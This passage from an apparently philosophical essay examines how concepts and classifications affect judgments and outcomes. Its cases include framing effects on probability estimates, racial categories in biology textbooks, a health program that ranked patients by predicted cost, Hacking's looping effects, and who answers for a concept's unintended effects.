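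Ding and Feldman also found no effect on a choice between a safe payment and a bet. In the 2003 experiment, 23 per cent of people took the bet with one wording and 11 per cent with the other, but in theirs 21 and 24 per cent did. This doesn't show that people ignore such shifts when they act, because the bet was much like the question about share prices, where the wording had hardly changed anyone's estimate. An experiment by Feng and colleagues, which Ding and Feldman describe, suggests that groupings can affect real decisions. When the researchers grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university, people tended to pick a set that was more varied in that attribute. Experienced recruiters did the same.

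### Whether a better reasoner would be immune

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains partition dependence by assuming that people combine the cases they can call to mind with a default on which every option is equally likely. In a simple version, someone adds one imaginary case of each option to the cases she remembers. Suppose she remembers N similar weeks, in n of which Sunday was the hottest day, and the question suggests M options. Her estimate is then

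(n + 1) / (N + M).

If Sunday was hottest in one of ten weeks, she will answer 2/12, or about 17 per cent, when the question suggests two options, and 2/17, or about 12 per cent, when it suggests seven. If it was hottest in ten of a hundred weeks, her answers will be about 11 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The partition matters less as she learns more, which fits what Fox and Clemen found.

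Her answers are still inconsistent, since both questions are about the same event. She could avoid this by assigning a probability to each day and using those probabilities however the question is worded. Similarly, the students could have listed the missing causes themselves. To this extent, the effect is a reasoning error and is consistent with the separation view.

Someone who knows almost nothing about a question needs a starting point. If she treats the options as equally likely, her probabilities depend on which options she has listed, and she can't tell whether she chose the right list just by being consistent afterwards. The choice is easy for days of the week, but for the causes of a new disease she may have several reasonable lists and little evidence to choose between them. Her probabilities then depend partly on how she divides up the options, though more evidence will usually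 reduce this effect.

### Race in biology lessons

The education researcher Brian Donovan tested whether categories in a textbook affect what pupils believe about people. In an experiment published in 2017, 135 American pupils aged roughly 12 to 15 read four lessons on human bones and genetic diseases. He randomly assigned them, within their classrooms, to versions that either described the differences by race or left out the racial terms. Over three months, the pupils who read the racial version came to see more genetic difference between races than the others did. Although the lessons didn't mention intelligence, these pupils also became more inclined to believe that races differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. They became less interested in mixing with people of other races and less supportive of policies to reduce racial inequality in education.

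*Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* uses this experiment to show how textbooks can encourage people to think that genes fix what a group is like. But the two versions differed in more than their categories. The racial version also included information about which diseases are more common in which groups. The pupils then drew conclusions about intelligence that this information didn't support.

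Later work suggests that people who know more genetics are less likely to make this mistake. Donovan's group taught pupils about human genetic variation, including that people of the same race differ genetically far more than the races differ on average. According to *Can genomic research make a useful contribution to social policy?*, this teaching reduced essentialist beliefs (that a group's genes determine its abilities and behaviour) more among pupils who already understood genetics well. In *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned white Americans to take an ancestry test or not. The test had no significant effect on essentialist beliefs on average, but they fell among those who knew most about genetics and rose among those who knew least.

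The later lessons added a lot of material, so their success doesn't confirm that racial terms alone had the effect Donovan reported in 2017. The 2017 finding comes from a small sample, and an independent team would need to repeat the same comparison to confirm it. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* also warns that learning genetics doesn't by itself prevent people from believing that genes determine everything.

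If the finding holds up, pupils' bad reasoning explains most of it, but a publisher can't correct that by reasoning better herself. She has to write for the pupils she will have. In some cases a finer distinction would help. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is more common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, which includes parts of Africa, India and the Mediterranean but not all of Africa. Teaching this would give pupils more accurate information than teaching that the disease is more common among "Black people", and less reason to think of race as a deep biological division.

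### Ranking patients by cost

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and automatically selected the top 3 per cent. It did not use race as an input, and at any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off, they averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their costs were no higher because health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

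Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They got this figure by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, though people often quote it as the effect of predicting illness instead of cost. When they trained new programs, the share was 14.1 per cent for the one that predicted cost and 26.7 per cent for the one that predicted chronic illnesses. So changing what the program tracked nearly doubled the share, but left it well below 46.5 per cent.

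The case is now mainly of historical interest. The program's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the disparity. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent. In 2024 the US government issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. It is hard to tell how many health systems still rank patients by cost, because outsiders can rarely inspect commercial programs.

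Bad reasoning by the program can't explain the disparity, because a program that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would have produced much the same ranking. The disparity also didn't depend on anyone reacting to the ranking. People's earlier behaviour explains why patients' costs didn't match how ill they were, but given that mismatch, anyone who selected patients by cost would leave out some of the sickest.

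Suppose a hospital sincerely wants to help its sickest patients but treats a patient's need as nothing more than her predicted cost. If it switches to predicting illness, it will help different people, although its aim is the same. Its mistake therefore lies in what it tracks, and the program's accuracy about costs would make that mistake harder to notice. A defender of the separation view could say that the concept of cost was harmless, and that the health systems went wrong by caring about money more than illness. Some may have done so, but that would not explain this hospital's mistake.

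### People who know how others classify them

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that people often change when others classify them, whereas a mushroom doesn't change when a cook learns to call it poisonous. When people change in this way, he thought, the classification may have to change as well. He called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. Doctors had reported very few cases before about 1970, but in the following years several became famous, and by the mid-1980s there were thousands. The early patients typically had two or three personalities. According to Hacking, the average had risen to 17 within a decade, and having many personalities had become one of the symptoms doctors looked for.

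This history fits Hacking's account, but it has other explanations. Doctors who had heard of the disorder may have started diagnosing it in patients they would previously have put in some other category. Some psychiatrists thought the disorder had always been common and that their predecessors had missed it. Either could explain the rise in diagnoses even if no patient had changed. The growing number of personalities is better evidence that patients did change, but it grew partly because therapists encouraged patients to look for more.

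Philosophers have also questioned how far looping extends. Jonathan Tsou argues that biological causes keep some disorders, such as schizophrenia, fairly stable however people classify them. Rachel Cooper objects that a kind can change in response to us and still be a natural kind. Bacteria, for instance, evolve resistance to our drugs. Hacking answered that bacteria don't react to knowing what we call them. That is a difference in how the change comes about, but it doesn't show that human kinds are less real.

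Experiments can test parts of the loop. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* describes one by Dar-Nimrod and colleagues, who gave 162 undergraduates a made-up news report that explained obesity by genes, by psychology and society, or not at all. Those who read the genetic explanation ate more in a later task. If people who learn that doctors class them as obese react in the same way, the genetic explanation could make obesity more common. But the experiment was short, and it changed what the students believed about the causes of obesity, not whether anyone classed them as obese.

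Schools provide evidence over longer periods. In 2005 Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on whether teachers' expectations are self-fulfilling. They concluded that this does happen, but that the effects are usually small and tend to fade. They also concluded that teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate. The effects may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups. So classing a child as slow may do some harm, but there is little evidence that such labels generally determine how children turn out.

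Looping can occur without anyone making a mistake. A patient may sensibly change how she describes her symptoms after learning which ones will get her treatment. Good's theorem doesn't cover cases like this, in which other people react. A doctor could avoid starting a loop by keeping the category to himself and treating everyone as before, but a diagnosis is of little use unless somebody acts on it.

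### Values that nobody intended

Some philosophers of science go further and argue that a concept can promote values that its users don't hold. They usually say "promote" rather than "cause" because other things also affect whether anyone adopts the values. Economists, for example, long counted only paid work as labour. Suppose a woman leaves a paid job to look after her father and works as many hours as before. On that definition, the country has lost a worker. A minister who wants more people in work then has a reason to get her back into a job but none to support her at home, even if the economist who drew up the figures thinks care is as valuable as any job.

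The argument draws on Hans Radder's claim, from the philosophy of technology, that if we want a technology to work, we ought to bring about the conditions it needs, including conditions on how people behave. A railway timetable, for instance, is useless unless people agree on the time. Similarly, people who want to act on a concept can take on commitments by doing so. Federica Russo gives the example of obesity. If only biochemical factors count as its causes, health services will look for ways to alter people's bodies, such as surgery. If poverty and the food industry count too, governments also have a reason to regulate what companies sell. Russo thinks the first understanding favours individual responsibility and the second favours treating health as a public good.

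Similar effects can occur unintentionally. Since the late 1970s, epidemiologists have increasingly studied disease through molecules in the body, partly to balance their colleagues' enthusiasm for genes with attention to what people are exposed to. They learned a great deal about how exposure leads to disease, but public health officials can't do much with a list of molecules. The research may also have inadvertently strengthened the impression that only biochemical causes are real.

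"Promote" has several meanings here. An official who reads only about biochemical causes can still ask about poverty. If she forgets to, she is like the students who saw the shortened diagram, and better reasoning would help. But if nobody has recorded patients' incomes, she can't work out by reasoning how much poverty matters. The effect then comes from the choice of what to record, as it did when interviewers asked only wives about domestic violence. A concept can also make some policies easier to defend than others, but a government that knows poverty causes obesity may still do nothing about it.

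### Who has to answer for the effects

Nearly any choice of concept could count as value-laden in Ward's sense of affecting something of value, even one made by a coin toss, if it settled the fate of the Alabama sturgeon. Having an effect is therefore not enough to make someone answerable for it. The boy who inherited the dyers' field guide had no other guide and no reason to suspect that his left anything out. If his neighbour falls ill, the boy's way of sorting mushrooms helps explain why, but it would be unfair to ask him to justify it.

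Heather Douglas thinks scientists have the same responsibility for unintended consequences as everyone else. A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she doesn't notice a risk she should have noticed. Douglas mainly has in mind the consequences of errors, but the same standard applies to concepts. Someone seems answerable for a concept's effect if she could reasonably have foreseen it, the effect matters morally, and she could have chosen differently without giving up something more important.

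The developers of the cost program meet these conditions fairly clearly. Researchers had already shown that Black Americans often received less care than white Americans with the same illnesses. The developers may not have intended any harm, but they could have used health systems' records to check whether costs matched illness. After 2019, a developer who ranked patients by cost without checking would be harder to excuse.

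Donovan's experiment makes a weaker case against textbook publishers, because there is less evidence for the effect. Answering for a choice only means owing a justification for it, and a publisher might have a good one, since pupils may need to learn which groups have a higher risk of a disease. If the publisher can teach this equally well in terms of ancestry, it has less excuse for using race. A teacher whose school provides the book has less control over its categories, but can still warn pupils against drawing conclusions about intelligence.

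Deciding what someone owes is harder when the effect depends on other people's choices. Someone who writes an honest guide to toxic fungi can foresee that a poisoner may read it, but she has good reason to think it will save far more people than it harms, and the poisoner is responsible for what he does with it. A doctor who introduces a new diagnosis has less reason to disclaim responsibility for how patients react, because they may be doing exactly what he asked by learning to see themselves in his terms.
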